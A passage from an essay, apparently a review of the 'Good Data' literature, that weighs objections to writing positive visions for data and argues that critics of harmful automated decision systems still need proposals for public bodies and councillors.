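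The fear of colonial values is more serious. The editors share it, and it is a large part of why they left "good" undefined. A vision that academics in rich countries write for everyone else deserves suspicion. But this objection concerns who should write the vision, and it gives communities no reason not to write their own.

Another danger is that companies already talk about doing good. Magalhães and Couldry (2021), in *Giving by Taking Away*, examined how big technology companies publicly describe the "social good" projects they lead and finance. Aula and Bowles, in *Stepping back from data and AI for good*, trace how "Data for Good" and "AI for Good" grew from a slogan into a research programme whose researchers see it as a field. Gilbert's book shows how little the phrase "good data" rules out. According to Eden, Gilbert also wants big technology firms to open up their data to help with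 large social problems. Daly and her co-authors favour open data too, so without their politics pillar the two programmes would be hard to tell apart on this point.

Optimists can also wrongly assume that better data will lead to a better society. Marlee Tichenor, another contributor to the chapter by Beresford and colleagues, interviewed statisticians who work on the United Nations' development goals. One of them complained of colleagues who seemed to believe that if every country registered its births and deaths on time, many other problems of health and development would "magically" go away. He called this illusion a "huge Achilles' heel".

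Criticism can also succeed without offering a vision. In the same chapter, Joanna Redden draws on research into harmful automated decision systems that public bodies and others have withdrawn. Criticism and campaigning by civil society were often crucial to those withdrawals. A claimant who proves that a program wrongly stopped her benefits does not have to design a better program. Susser would agree, since he thinks much critique remains to be done. He also rejects the engineers' demand that critics "propose some solutions", because such solutions usually help a technology do what its makers intended with less discrimination, and he wants critics to propose different goals.

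The case for doing so is strongest after a campaign has won. Suppose a council scraps a model that scored families for the risk of child neglect. Its social workers still have to decide whom to visit and what to write down afterwards. If the campaigners have no view on this, the council will probably ask a software company. Public bodies seldom give up a task because the tool for it was bad, so this situation must be common.

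Elected politicians also seem to need proposals they can vote for. Elise Renkema and Iris Muis, who taught classes on data and algorithms to city councillors in the Netherlands, found that councillors often considered themselves laypeople and doubted they could make decisions on the subject. Some saw data as a neutral tool and so had developed no political vision for it. "Leave the IT questions to the IT experts" was a common reply. A list of abuses might alarm these councillors, but they would not learn from it what kind of system to ask for.

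Susser's distinction between new goals and cleaner versions of the old ones is also a fair test of Good Data. Consistent, accessible and well-sourced records would help a school do whatever it was already doing. The Yawuru survey of Broome instead changed what the data were for, so it is a competing vision in Susser's sense.
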